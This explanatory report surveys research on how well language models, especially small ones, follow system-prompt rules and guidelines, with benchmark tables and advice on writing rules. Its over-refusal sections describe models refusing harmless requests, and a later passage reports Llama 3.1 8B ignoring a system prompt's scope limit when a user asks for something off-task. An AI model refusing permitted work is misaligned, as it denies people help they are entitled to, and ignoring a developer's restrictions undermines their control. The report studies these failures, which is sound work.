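If failures on different rules are independent, a model that follows each of five rules 90% of the time will follow all five in about 59% of replies (0.90⁵ = 0.59). With ten rules at 95% each, the figure is about 60% (0.95¹⁰ = 0.60). A model that seems dependable on each rule can therefore break at least one in about two replies out of five. To follow all ten rules in 90% of replies, it would need to follow each one about 99% of the time. When the rates differ between rules, multiplying them together gives the share of replies that follow every rule.

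*MulDimIF* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on how well small models follow checkable rules. It has 1,200 test instructions with rules of up to four types: content (such as required keywords), format, language and length. Equal numbers of instructions have one, two, three and four types of rule, with one or two rules of each type. A program checked the replies, and the table shows the percentage that satisfied every rule.

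| Model | 1–2 rules | 2–4 rules | 3–6 rules | 4–8 rules | Predicted for 4–8 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | 65 | 41 | 27 | 12 | 11 |
| Qwen3 8B (2025) | 88 | 60 | 46 | 31 | 35 |
| Qwen3 8B with reasoning | 87 | 68 | 53 | 36 | 39 |
| Qwen3 32B with reasoning | 86 | 73 | 61 | 46 | 48 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 84 | 69 | 57 | 45 | 43 |

The last column is the product of the model's compliance rates for the four types of rule. Without reasoning, Qwen3 8B complied with 84% of content requirements, 72% of format requirements, 83% of language requirements and 70% of length requirements. Multiplying these gives 35%, and the actual rate for the rules together was 31%. The product is within about four points of the actual rate for every model in the table, so a developer who has measured each type of rule separately can get a fair estimate for a handful of them together.

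Qwen3 8B did slightly better than GPT-4o with one or two rules but fell well behind with four to eight. Written reasoning made no difference to Qwen3 8B on the easiest instructions and added five to eight points on the rest. But training a model to reason doesn't always help. A version of Llama 3.1 8B that learned to reason from examples by DeepSeek R1, a much larger model, did slightly worse overall than the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B.

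Rules are never completely independent, so the share of replies that satisfy all of them can be higher or lower than the formula predicts. Failures cluster because some requests are harder than others, and this leaves more replies with no failures. If a model follows each rule 99% of the time on half the requests and 81% on the other half, its average is 90%, but it satisfies five rules at once in 65% of replies, compared with the 59% the formula predicts. One mistake can also break several rules, as when a reply runs too long and the application cuts it off before the required closing sentence.

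Following one rule can also make another harder to follow. For example, an 80-word limit makes it harder to include five bullet points and a full explanation. In *Instruction Capacity*, Kutomanov (2026) points out that most tests apply all the rules to one coherent text, so adding a rule makes the whole task harder. Kutomanov's test avoids this by having the model replace certain words with others in a meaningless text. GPT-4o mini could handle about 37 of these replacement rules while making 95% of the replacements correctly, but the rules in a real system prompt are much more varied and usually harder.

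The share of responses that follow every rule can't be higher than the compliance rate for the hardest rule or lower than 100% minus the sum of the rules' failure rates, however the failures are correlated. If a model follows each of five rules in 90% of responses, it follows all five in between 50% and 90% of responses.

### Ten rules and more

With longer lists, models also start to follow each individual rule less often. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) gave five models between 10 and 160 rules for a short essay. Every list included the same five rules: a word-count range, a fixed first word, a fixed closing sentence, a set number of paragraphs and a ban on exclamation marks. Each of the other rules required or banned a word. The table shows the percentage of replies that followed every rule, based on 160 replies per entry.

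| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 27B | 59 | 35 | 9 | 0.6 |
| Qwen 35B | 73 | 45 | 10 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85 | 59 | 12 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 92 | 83 | 31 | 1.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 94 | 75 | 24 | 0 |

At 80 rules, the five models together produced four fully compliant replies out of 800. At 120 rules they produced none.

Sonnet 5 satisfied all 40 rules in 24% of replies, compared with the 77% predicted if each rule had kept the compliance rate it had in a list of ten. That prediction should have been too low, because the rules Eliav added were mostly easier than the five fixed ones, so the longer list itself evidently made each rule harder to follow. Qwen 27B's results were closer to the predictions from the same calculation, 35% for 20 rules and 12% for 40, but its rate with ten rules was already much lower than Sonnet 5's.

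None of these models is small. Even the 27B model, with reasoning switched off, broke at least one rule in two out of five replies when given ten rules. A model with 8 billion parameters or fewer would probably do worse, and the results from Ye and colleagues with four to eight rules also suggest this.

Rules that apply only in certain situations may be harder still. Mu and colleagues took the system prompt of a real text adventure game and added 1 to 20 if-then rules, each requiring the model to output specific text under a particular condition. They then triggered the conditions with prepared user messages, which contained no tricks or conflicting requests, and checked the replies with simple functions. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek V3 and the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 all followed a few rules reasonably well, but their pass rates approached zero as the number of rules grew.

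Mu and colleagues found an average of 5.1 guardrails in real prompts, which is towards the easier end of that range. But many prompts contain more, and the test did not include any small open models. A small model that starts to fail with fewer guardrails could already fail on an ordinary prompt.

Some reports on long lists look much more encouraging because they count each rule separately. In IFScale, a test by Jaroslawicz and colleagues, models write a business report that has to include up to 500 given words. Kutomanov, who reviews this work, says the best of 20 models included 68% of the words when there were 500. That is impressive for such a long list, but the model still left out about 160 words. Some models stayed almost perfect up to a certain number of words and then declined quickly, while others declined steadily from the start.

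The scoring method can affect results as much as the model does. Harada and colleagues gave models up to ten of IFEval's rules at once. According to Kutomanov's review, a model judge rated 65.7% of the replies to prompts with ten rules as fully compliant, while a program rated 21.3% that way. A model judge can easily miss one broken rule out of ten.

### Compliance over a long conversation

A system prompt is supposed to apply to every reply, so small failure rates add up. If a model follows all its rules in 98% of replies, and the replies are independent, it will complete a 20-reply conversation without breaking a rule only about two-thirds of the time.

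The failure rate also rises as the conversation continues. Kutomanov's review covers several tests of this, including Multi-IF, which extends IFEval to three turns and adds a rule at the second and third. Compliance fell with every turn for all 14 models. For o1-preview, a large reasoning model from 2024, it fell from 87.7% to 70.7%. Part of that decline comes from the extra rules, since later replies have more to satisfy.

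SEQUOR separates the two causes better. It uses 50-turn conversations and includes a condition with a single, unchanging rule. Even in that condition, compliance fell by more than 11% between the first turn and the last. It fell by more than 38% when there were several rules from the start, and by more than 40% when rules were added one at a time. When the user replaced a rule halfway through, compliance with the new rule started at the original level but then declined faster. SEQUOR uses a model to judge compliance, so its exact figures are less certain than those from studies that check compliance with a program.

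In *One Battle After Another*, Jia, Shen and colleagues (2025) had a simulated user change the topic and the rules from turn to turn and end the conversation after three failures in a row. Programs checked nine of the twelve groups of rules, and a model judge checked the other three. On average, GPT-5 gave about 14 fully compliant replies in 19 turns, while Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3 each gave about four in eight. All ten models tested were large, and their performance fell most steeply around the fourth and eleventh turns.

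Failures also tended to persist. After a failed turn, GPT-5 satisfied all the rules on the next turn only 29% of the time, and most of the other models did so 16% to 24% of the time. The rules may have been hard, or the models may have continued in the style of their own earlier replies. The test doesn't distinguish between these explanations. Either way, an application can't count on the model to correct itself after a mistake.

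These results don't directly measure how well a small model follows a fixed system prompt. In the test by Jia and colleagues, the rules kept changing and arrived in the user's messages, which is harder than following a fixed list. Still, if a small model follows its rules less reliably in a single reply, a smaller decline will make it unusable. A developer should test it with conversations as long as the ones users will have, and score every reply.

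Repeating rules near the end of the input can help models follow them. In MMMT-IF, a test in which models answer questions about images over as many as 20 turns, rules accumulate between the questions. The average share of rules satisfied fell from 81% on the first turn to 64% on the twentieth. Repeating all the rules at the end of the input raised compliance by 22.3 points on average, so much of the difficulty was in finding the rules within the input. A system prompt stays at the top of the input and gets further from the latest message with every turn. The application can add a short reminder near the end, and other methods strengthen the system prompt's effect while the model is generating.

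### Writing the rules

The right number of rules depends on how many failures the application can tolerate. With five rules, a model must follow each one about 98% of the time for 90% of its replies to satisfy them all. Qwen3 8B fell well short of that on every type of rule that Ye and colleagues tested. Developers using a model of this size should therefore expect some replies to break a rule even with a short list, and should decide which failures matter. A reply that runs ten words too long rarely does harm, but a missing bracket can crash the program that reads the reply.

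The easiest way to improve compliance is to remove rules that the prompt doesn't need. A rule that the model almost always follows without being told adds little but length. Software can enforce some other rules, for instance by constraining the output to a schema or adding a fixed closing sentence. If the application can recognise when a conditional rule applies, it can insert that rule only for the relevant messages, so the model never has to choose among 20 if-then rules.

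Compliance also depends on the kind of rule. Six large models that Dong and colleagues examined followed an instruction to add a title in a special format in all ten versions in 96% of cases, compared with 57% for valid JSON and 39% for writing everything in capitals. Ye and colleagues tested four types of rule on Qwen3 8B and found length the hardest. Models process text in tokens, so they have no direct count of words or letters. If a length rule is essential, limiting the number of bullet points may work better than limiting words, since the large models were much more consistent with bullet points.

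Ye and colleagues also compared three ways of presenting rules:

| Presentation | Qwen3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| With three worked examples that have rules of the same kind | 63% | 40% |
| As a list | 55% | 36% |
| Woven into the text of the request | 51% | 32% |

Each figure comes from 400 instructions, so a four-point gap in one model could be chance. But lists did better than woven-in rules in 15 of the 18 models and settings tested, and worse in only two. Worked examples are the best choice for both small models here if there is room for them, but three long examples could take up much of the prompt in a model with as little input space as Phi Silica.

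The choice of markup seems to matter less. Eliav wrote the same rules as plain text, markdown (a simple notation for headings and bullet points), prose and a table, and no format was reliably best. Qwen 35B scored up to about five points higher with plain text than with markdown at most list lengths. Gemini 3.5 Flash did much worse with prose and tables when there were 40 or more rules. On a separate collection of facts, markdown used about 26% more tokens than plain text, and tables used 37% more. Plain text with one rule per line is a sensible starting point for a small model.

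The evidence on rule order is less consistent. Kutomanov reports that Zeng and colleagues found that models of different sizes complied better when the hardest rules came first. In a different experiment, Li and colleagues asked models to include a list of given words. GPT-4 more often included words from the start of the list, while Llama 3 8B more often included words from the end. Putting the hardest rules first is therefore worth trying, but the reverse order is also worth testing on the model in question.

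There is better evidence for repeating the most important rule at the end of the prompt. Kutomanov describes experiments in which Mittal combined formatting rules with a second task, such as a chain of arithmetic problems. Compliance with the formatting rules fell by 2% to 21%. It fell most, by up to 50%, for rules about how the reply should end, and hardly changed for prohibitions. Repeating the instruction at the end of the prompt often restored compliance to between 90% and 100%. Formatting rules can also reduce accuracy on the second task. One model's accuracy on school arithmetic fell from 93% to 27% when it also had to follow a formatting rule, so developers need to measure answer quality as well as format.

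A program that checks whether a model followed a rule in a test can also check replies in the finished application. If a reply fails, the application can discard it and generate another before the user sees anything. Dong and colleagues found that Qwen3 4B and 8B with three attempts per prompt did better on IFEval++ than Llama 3.3 70B did with one. When a small model runs on the user's own machine, the main drawback of the extra attempts is the time they take.

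## Why general guidelines are hard to apply to particular cases

A word limit applies to every reply, but a guideline such as "Do not give medical advice" applies only to some messages, and its wording doesn't specify which. The model has to get several judgements right to follow it.

### One guideline and three messages

Suppose a company gives its staff a writing and scheduling assistant that runs on a small model, and the system prompt includes the sentence "Do not give medical advice". Three employees send it messages.

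- **"I missed yesterday's warfarin. Should I take two tablets tonight?"** The guideline plainly covers this message. Warfarin is a blood thinner, and too much of it can cause dangerous bleeding. The assistant should decline to advise on the dose and send the employee to a pharmacist or doctor.
- **"My doctor moved my appointment to three. Can you write to my manager asking if I can leave early?"** The guideline plainly doesn't cover this one. The assistant should write the message.
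- **"I get a headache most afternoons. Would drinking more water help?"** This is borderline. Drinking water is ordinary, harmless advice, but a headache that keeps coming back can be a symptom of something else.

Getting from the guideline to a good reply takes four steps:

1. **Notice** that the guideline bears on the message. It may be one sentence among dozens, and the employee won't mention it.
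2. **Interpret** it, for example by deciding whether a remark about water counts as medical advice.
3. **Weigh** it against its exceptions and against other guidelines, such as an instruction to answer every question fully.
4. **Act** on the result by writing a reply that fits it.

A language model may not go through these steps one by one, but it can fail at each of them separately. Small failure rates at each step add up, as they do when a model has to follow a list of rules.

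The assistant can fail by ignoring the guideline and telling the first employee to take two tablets, or by applying it too widely and refusing to write to the second employee's manager because the message contains the word "doctor". With the headache, it could fail either way, by confidently diagnosing dehydration or by refusing to discuss water at all. A developer who tests only messages like the one about warfarin will never see the second kind of failure, because an assistant that refused everything to do with health would pass.

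### Noticing that a guideline applies

In *Policy Compliance of User Requests in Natural Language for AI Systems*, Cisneros-Velarde (2026) tested whether models can name the policy, if any, that a request breaks. The benchmark has nine prohibitions that a technology company might impose and 225 requests, slightly more than half of which break none of them. These harmless requests are deliberately close to the policies. For example, one policy forbids requests for session cookies or session temporary files, and one harmless request is from someone who wants to store working files temporarily and delete them after two days.

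The highest accuracy was 53.3% for a 1B and an 8B model, and 55.1% for a 120B model. This makes the small models look nearly as good as the large one. But a program that answered "allowed" every time would also have scored about 53%, because that is the share of harmless requests. The counts behind the percentages show how differently the models behaved:

| Model and method | Violations flagged (of 105) | Right policy named | Harmless requests flagged (of 120) | Accuracy |
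|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, arguments for and against, reworded | 6 | 2 | 2 | 53.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, all policies in one prompt | 103 | 30 | 99 | 22.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, one policy at a time | 105 | 0 | 120 | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, one policy at a time, reworded | 32 | 23 | 23 | 53.3% |
| gpt-oss-120B, all policies in one prompt | 97 | 59 | 55 | 55.1% |

In the reworded versions, the model first listed the steps that would fulfil the request. It then answered whether those steps were associated with the forbidden action, instead of whether the request complied.

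The 1B model got its score by allowing almost everything. With all the policies in one prompt, the 8B model flagged 98% of the violations but also 83% of the harmless requests. With the reworded questions, it missed most violations, flagging 30% of them and 19% of the harmless requests. The rewording made the model much less likely to flag requests, but no better at telling violations from harmless requests. The 120B model flagged 92% of the violations and 46% of the harmless requests, so it was much better at telling them apart than its accuracy suggests.

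These scores may overstate the models' ability. Cisneros-Velarde tried 13 methods on each model, and 53.3% and 55.1% are the best results. He also asked the models directly about the policies, whereas an assistant in ordinary use has to notice by itself that a guideline applies. Newer small models may do better, though, since the ones tested date from 2024 and 2025.

### Interpreting the guideline

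The evidence on interpretation is more encouraging. In *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2026) compared how people and models judge cases where a rule's wording and purpose conflict. One rule bans shoes in a flat to keep the floor clean. Someone who walks in wearing brand-new shoes breaks the wording but not the purpose, and someone with filthy bare feet does the opposite.

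In the first experiment, 115 people and four large models rated whether the person in each story had broken the rule. Both the rule's wording and its purpose affected the ratings of people and of every model. The researchers also wrote new stories after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorised people's answers to them. Wording and purpose still affected the ratings, though both people and models gave the wording slightly less weight. In a follow-up with four newer models, the models' average ratings had a median correlation of 0.91 with people's under different system prompts and rating scales.

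This is good evidence that large models can work out what a rule is for, but it doesn't show that small ones can. The five experiments covered 13 models, and none with a published size has fewer than 90 billion parameters. Less capable models may also be more easily distracted. When the researchers added a sentence about a time limit, which has no effect on how long a model computes, two of the four original models ignored it, while all four of the newer models, chosen for being smaller and cheaper, changed their ratings. The two groups differ in more than size, so this is only a hint.

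The task was also easier than following a system prompt, because each story came with one rule, usually with its purpose, and a direct question about whether someone had broken it. The model didn't have to notice the rule, weigh it against others or change its own behaviour. Farajidizaji and Raina's work with reversed instructions shows that a small model can judge a text correctly and still fail to act on an instruction about it.

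### Weighing exceptions and priorities

A shop might allow refunds within seven days, refuse them for opened items, and still allow them for defective items. To answer a customer who has opened a box and found a broken kettle, a model must combine all three rules correctly. *RuleWeaver* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a refund policy like this to explain what its benchmark tests. The benchmark gives a model a scenario, a question and a pool of 200 rules, five of which matter. A model judge grades the answer, and its scores agreed fairly well with those of human graders.

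The 11 models were all large, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, and the researchers turned written reasoning off or down where they could. The best model scored about 54 out of 100. On average, the models correctly applied 34.6% of rules that had an exception, the lowest rate for any type of rule. These rules were only somewhat harder than the other types, since the highest rate was 42.7%, for rules that conflicted with other rules. The models scored 28.4 out of 100 on questions about which rule takes priority, the lowest of the seven types of question.

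Much of the difficulty was in finding the relevant rules, and 72% of answers missed at least one. When Yu and colleagues gave MiniMax-M2.7 only the five relevant rules, it cited 85% of them, compared with 59% when those five were among 200 rules. But even among answers that cited all five, 66% misapplied at least one cited rule, and 57% mishandled an exception or conflict.

Scores also fell as the number of reasoning steps grew, from 68 for two steps to 40 for three and 31 for four. A system prompt with a few guidelines is much simpler than a pool of 200 complex rules, so a small model won't necessarily do this badly with one. But the results suggest that adding an exception to a guideline gives the model another thing to get wrong.

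### Stating a rule and carrying it out

Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, used a very simple task to test whether a model does better when the prompt spells out exactly how to apply a guideline. They asked Llama 3.1 70B, a large model from 2024, whether all the numbers in a sequence were positive. In one version, they also told it to assume that the answer is yes, go through the numbers from left to right, and switch to no on reaching a counterexample. This procedure helped with short and medium sequences, but accuracy still collapsed on long ones.

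Barman and colleagues also tested small models with a rule in the prompt. They wrote 500 yes-or-no geometry problems, such as whether three points lie on a line, and the correct answer to half of them was yes. They told the models which test to apply and asked them to show their working. They then checked the working behind every correct answer the models gave.

| Model | Correct answer | Correct answer with sound working |
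|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80.0% | 69.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 66.2% | 64.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.2% | 37.2% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 51.2% | 8.6% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 12.8% | 0.2% |

Qwen3 8B nearly always applied the rule when it got the answer right. Qwen3 0.6B was right about half the time, which is chance level, and rarely applied the rule properly. Geometry needs exact arithmetic that most guidelines don't, so the percentages won't carry over. But the gap between the columns matters for guidelines too. An assistant that declines the warfarin question may have applied the guideline, or it may refuse any message containing the word "tablets". A test needs messages that would get different replies in those two cases, such as a request to order tablets of paper for the art room.

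### Refusing harmless requests

Researchers have studied one form of over-application in detail: refusing a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. They usually call it over-refusal.

These refusals are most common when the model has to use context. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) describes a test of four models on 340 harmless prompts. The models almost always answered requests for definitions and public information. They refused far more often when the context made an alarming request harmless, when the question concerned a fictional character's private details, or when the prompt set up a role to play. Llama 3.3, a large model, refused only 5.4% of the prompts overall, so a low average refusal rate can include much higher rates on particular kinds of prompts.

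Safety instructions in the system prompt can make this worse. In *AOR-Bench* (2026), a test of models that take spoken input, a safety prompt always produced the highest rate of wrongful refusals, up to 100%. Adding a written description of the background lowered the average rate for every model. The speech models may differ from text models of similar size, but the result fits the pattern in text models, where a general warning makes a model more cautious about everything and information about the situation helps it tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

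In *Please refuse to answer me!*, Qi, Lyu and colleagues (2026) found that when models wrongly refused, tokens that would have led away from a refusal were often still among the candidates for the next token, but the models didn't select them. So wrongful refusal depends at least partly on how the model ranks those candidates, and a system prompt can change that ranking.

### A vague prompt, principles and rules

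One experiment compared different ways of writing safety guidance for small models. A participant in a Harvard course on AI alignment wrote three system prompts:

- The **minimal** prompt is a few sentences long. It describes a helpful, honest and harmless assistant that briefly refuses unsafe requests and offers safer alternatives.
- The **principles** prompt has eight general values with a short explanation of each, such as respect for privacy, and asking about the user's intention when it is unclear.
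- The **rules** prompt has about thirty lines of specific instructions, sorted into categories such as privacy and how to refuse. One tells the model to refuse the unsafe part of a request and help with the rest.

The experiment tested each prompt alone and in every combination. It also included a condition with no system prompt, so it could measure the effect of the prompts and not only compliance. It used two 8-billion-parameter reasoning models. One was a version of DeepSeek-R1 with little safety training, and the other, RealSafe-R1, had extra training to refuse harmful requests. Each run used 200 harmful requests, 150 harmless requests that sound risky, and 50 especially difficult harmless ones, such as a request for help writing a suspicious-looking email to test a company's spam filter. The experiment also used 100 MMLU-Pro questions to check whether the prompts damaged general ability.

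Each prompt greatly increased how often the DeepSeek model refused harmful requests. The minimal prompt also led to noticeably more wrongful refusals than no prompt or either of the two longer prompts. Combinations that included the minimal prompt tended to have more wrongful refusals too. One plausible reason is that "refuse if unsafe" doesn't explain how to tell what is unsafe, so the model refuses in unclear cases.

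The effects of the principles prompt and the rules prompt did not clearly differ. With the rules prompt, the model refused somewhat more harmful requests but also more of the difficult harmless ones, as one would expect if the prompt simply made it refuse more often. These differences were small compared with the variation between runs.

The prompts had much less effect on RealSafe-R1, which refused 98% to 100% of the difficult harmless requests. With a suitable prompt, the DeepSeek model came within 5% of RealSafe-R1's refusal rate on harmful requests, while refusing about half as many of the difficult harmless requests and between a tenth and a fifth as many of the other harmless ones.

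The comparison between the two models is weak evidence about prompting versus safety training, because one was built on Qwen3 8B and the other on Llama 3.1 8B. The comparison between prompts doesn't have that problem, but it rests on three runs with small samples. With 50 requests in a run, chance alone can move a refusal rate near 50% by about 14 points in either direction. The experiment also capped the length of replies, and the DeepSeek model often ran out of tokens before it gave an answer. This lowered its MMLU-Pro scores and may have affected the refusal rates.

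The finding about the minimal prompt may also be specific to the model. It did not recur with GPT-4o, a large model for which every system prompt increased both kinds of refusal. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused the fewest difficult harmless requests when given principles, while Gemini 2.5 Flash refused the fewest when given rules. The experiment supports giving an 8B model more guidance than a bare instruction to be safe, but it doesn't support a general preference for rules over principles.

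### "Always" and "never"

Developers can often write the same guideline as a prohibition or as a positive instruction. Two studies seem to disagree about which works better.

In *C3AI*, Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 8B on written principles. This differs from putting the principles in a system prompt, but it still tests how well a small model takes them up. They trained one version on 58 principles from Anthropic. A separate copy of Llama 3 8B then compared that version's replies to 300 user messages with the replies of the model before this training, one principle at a time. A score of 50% means the training made no difference.

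The trained model did best on specific prohibitions. It won 63% of comparisons on avoiding aggression and 62% on being cautious about medical advice. It did badly on abstract, positive principles, winning 25% of comparisons on putting humanity first, for example. Eight of the ten highest-scoring principles were negative, and eight of the ten lowest-scoring ones were positive.

But most of the negative principles were also more specific, so the results don't show whether negative wording or specificity made the difference. The lowest score, 23%, went to a negatively worded principle about ethical sensitivity, which is about as abstract as the positive ones that failed. That suggests specificity matters more. The judge was also a small model, and may have had as much trouble applying the abstract principles as the trained model did.

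One result in the same study favours positive wording. Before any training, Kyrychenko and colleagues had Llama 3 8B use a principle to choose between two replies, then checked whether people had preferred the same one. Positive wording raised the odds of agreement by 27%, or about six percentage points. The principle of caution about medical advice ranked near the bottom on this test, with 51% agreement, when guessing would give 50%. So a small model can learn a prohibition fairly well without producing the replies that people prefer.

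The opposing evidence comes from *I Tested LLM Agents on Simple Safety Rules*, a small test of agents moving through a grid. Two of its rules were prohibitions (never step on a red tile, never pick up a blue key) and one was positive (always pick up a yellow ball before opening any door). The six models followed the positive rule best. However, many agents couldn't handle objects well enough to open a door, so they had no chance to break that rule, and the author warns that high scores often reflected this inability. The test also ran only ten trials per condition, and its rules differed in much more than wording.

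Neither study compares the same guideline in both forms, so neither shows whether "always" or "never" works better in a small model's system prompt. The grid test does show how much a rule can interfere with the task. On one map, where the agent only had to walk around a red area, adding the rule cut the average success rate from 80% to 14%.

### Which values a written policy changes

Some guidelines ask the model to balance values rather than refuse requests. *MedConstBench* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested three such policies on 400 invented clinical dilemmas and 400 medical ethics questions. The system prompt contained either the American Medical Association's (AMA) code of duties for doctors, World Health Organization (WHO) guidance on AI in health, a short "first, do no harm" instruction, or no policy.

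Other models scored each reply from 0 to 2 on four values: respect for the patient's choices, avoiding harm, doing good, and fairness. Their averaged scores agreed with human scores almost as well as people agreed with each other.

Fairness and respect for the patient's choices changed most. Doing good hardly changed on average, because the models already scored 1.89 out of 2 on the dilemmas with no policy. The table shows overall scores on the dilemmas for the four small models:

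| Model | No policy | AMA | WHO | "First, do no harm" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B (2024) | 1.57 | 1.67 | 1.25 | 1.45 |
| MiMo 7B (2025) | 1.52 | 1.54 | 1.71 | 1.56 |
| Qwen2.5 7B (2024) | 1.72 | 1.72 | 1.82 | 1.72 |
| Qwen3 8B (2025) | 1.57 | 1.64 | 1.72 | 1.60 |

The WHO guidance was the best policy for three of these models and by far the worst for Llama 3 8B, whose scores fell on all four values. Llama's scores may have dropped because it refused or gave evasive answers, which would lose marks on every value. On the questions about medical ethics, the same policy slightly raised Llama's score. A developer can't assume that a policy that improves one 8B model will be safe for another, or even for the same model on a different kind of question.

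The improvements also call for caution, because the scoring gives full marks when a reply addresses a value explicitly and only half when it does so implicitly. The WHO guidance stresses patients' choices and fair access, so some of the improvement may come from replies that mention those values more but don't reach better decisions.

### Rewriting the guideline

The company could replace "Do not give medical advice" with something like this:

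> Do not tell users what to do about an illness, a symptom or a medicine, because wrong advice could injure someone. This includes diagnoses, doses, and starting or stopping a treatment. If a user asks whether to take two tablets after missing a dose, for example, do not advise on the dose. Send users with such questions to a pharmacist or doctor. Help as usual with messages, appointments and leave requests that mention health, such as a message to a manager about a doctor's appointment. You may give general tips about water, breaks and posture, but if a symptom is severe or keeps coming back, also suggest seeing a doctor. For example, if a user gets a headache most afternoons and asks about drinking water, say that it may help, and suggest seeing a doctor because the headaches keep coming back. If someone may be in immediate danger, tell them to call the emergency services. This comes before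 every other instruction.

The parts of this version have different amounts of evidence behind them.

Naming the specific behaviours has the most support for small models. The vague prompt caused more wrongful refusals in the Harvard experiment, and the trained Llama 3 8B did better on specific principles than on abstract ones. Both results favour specific instructions, though both have other possible explanations.

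The evidence for the worked examples is indirect. Ye and colleagues found that examples helped two 8B models follow checkable rules, and they may also help with guidelines. The examples should include a harmless message that sounds medical, since wrongful refusals tend to happen with such messages.

The exceptions address a real problem, but none of these studies shows that a small model will apply them correctly. Large models often misapplied exceptions in RuleWeaver. It is probably best to include only exceptions that prevent a failure the developer has seen.

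The evidence for stating the reason for a rule comes only from large models, whose judgements reflected a rule's purpose when the story stated it. Stating the reason adds only a few words to a prompt, so it is worth trying.

**The line about emergencies** has the least evidence behind it. Questions about priority were the hardest type for large models, and these studies didn't test small models on them. If emergencies are likely, the application should also show emergency contacts outside the conversation, so that they don't depend on the model.

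The new version is also about thirty times as long as the original, and longer prompts can make a model worse at following its other rules. Taking that risk makes sense for a guideline if breaking it could hurt someone, but not for every preference about tone.

The company should test both versions on its own model, with many messages of each of the three kinds, and count the two types of failure separately. A small first test can rule out a bad choice. With only 30 dilemmas, Yang and colleagues picked the same policy as with all 400 about 90% of the time. But they averaged graded scores from several judges, so a test that gives each reply a single pass or fail will need more messages.

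## When instructions move to the system message or the user contradicts them

Most of the tests described so far put the rules and the task together in one user message. In a finished application, the rules are usually in the system message, and users who have never seen them may ask for something the rules forbid. Some small models' compliance falls by about ten percentage points when the rules move to the system message. It falls much further when the user contradicts the rules, and several well-known small models then follow the system message in only about one reply in ten.

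### The same rules in a different message

Mu and colleagues built a benchmark called System-IFEval from IFEval's prompts. They used GPT-4o to split each prompt into a task and up to three rules, then put the rules in the system message and left the task in the user message. In one case, the system message requires at least 12 placeholders in square brackets, such as [address], and the user asks for a résumé for a school leaver, which doesn't conflict with the rule.

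Llama 3.2 3B followed every rule in 59% of replies, Llama 3 8B in 65% and Llama 3.1 8B in 66%. Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B, also a small model, reached 83%, above GPT-4o's 78%. All these models date from 2024.

Mu and colleagues also ran some models with the same rules at the start of the user's message to see how much the placement mattered. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison in *IHEval*. The two studies score replies differently, so the percentages can be compared only within a row.

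| Model | Study | Rules in the user message | Rules in the system message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Mu and colleagues | 77.9 | 66.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Zhang and colleagues | 80.7 | 71.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | Zhang and colleagues | 77.0 | 71.4 |
| Qwen2 7B | Zhang and colleagues | 58.1 | 48.7 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | Zhang and colleagues | 53.9 | 54.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Mu and colleagues | 92.1 | 87.9 |
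| GPT-4o | Mu and colleagues | 84.3 | 78.1 |

Llama 3.1 8B lost about ten points in both studies. Mistral 7B lost nothing, but it was the weakest model to begin with. Mu and colleagues conclude that skill at following rules in the user's message doesn't always carry over to the system message. Training is probably the cause, since the gap slightly reversed in a version of Llama 3 8B they trained on more varied system prompts.

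The loss also seems to depend on how hard the rules are. Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, gave eight models one simple rule at a time, such as answering in JSON or avoiding emojis. Average compliance was at least 94% for every model, wherever the rule was placed, so a prompt with a single easy rule may lose almost nothing.

Compliance falls a little further when the conversation includes earlier turns. Across six large models, Zhang and colleagues found that average compliance was 85.9% when everything was in one message and 83.5% when the rules were in the system message. It was 79.6% when an earlier exchange came between the system message and the request, even though the reply in that exchange had obeyed the rules.

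A published IFEval score is therefore likely to overstate how well a small model will follow a system prompt. Applications that write the user message themselves, for example when someone presses a button to summarise a page, can avoid this problem by putting the rules in that message, next to the task.

### The instruction hierarchy

When a user's message contradicts the system prompt, the developer depends on precedence, the model's trained tendency to follow the system prompt anyway. The usual framework for this comes from OpenAI's *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), which argued that models gave a developer's instructions the same priority as text from users and web pages.

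Their solution was to rank system messages above user messages, and user messages above the output of tools such as web search. The ranking applies only when instructions conflict, so the model should still follow a lower-ranked instruction that fits with the higher ones. If the system message sets up a car sales assistant, the model should agree to a user's request to speak Spanish, but not to requests to become a gardening assistant or explain the equations of fluid flow. Wallace and colleagues wanted the model to ignore such conflicting instructions where possible and otherwise refuse.

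OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to apply this ranking and has since built a dataset, IH-Challenge, to train models to do so. The ranking describes how a model should behave, but a small model from another company may have had little training to follow it.

### Requests outside the prompt's scope

In the earlier sales-email example, Llama 3.1 8B wrote the email about the Apple TV subscription and GPT-4o did not. Llama's email opened by explaining how the sender had come across Tim Cook's name, as cold sales emails often do. It followed the prompt's style but not its restriction on scope. The user never mentioned the restriction, so the model had to detect the conflict without help.

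This case comes from RealGuardrails, a benchmark that Mu and colleagues based on 14 real system prompts. They edited the prompts for clarity and added an instruction to stay on task. The benchmark has two sets of test cases:

- **239 handwritten cases**, in which the user's message either fits the system prompt or conflicts with it. About half of them add a list of banned words to the prompt.
- **504 distractor cases**, in which the conversation contains 5, 10 or 20 examples of an unrelated task, either role-play or translation. For instance, an assistant for analysing startups receives an unfinished chat between two strangers about karaoke and books. It should explain what it is for, and it fails if it writes the next line of the chat.

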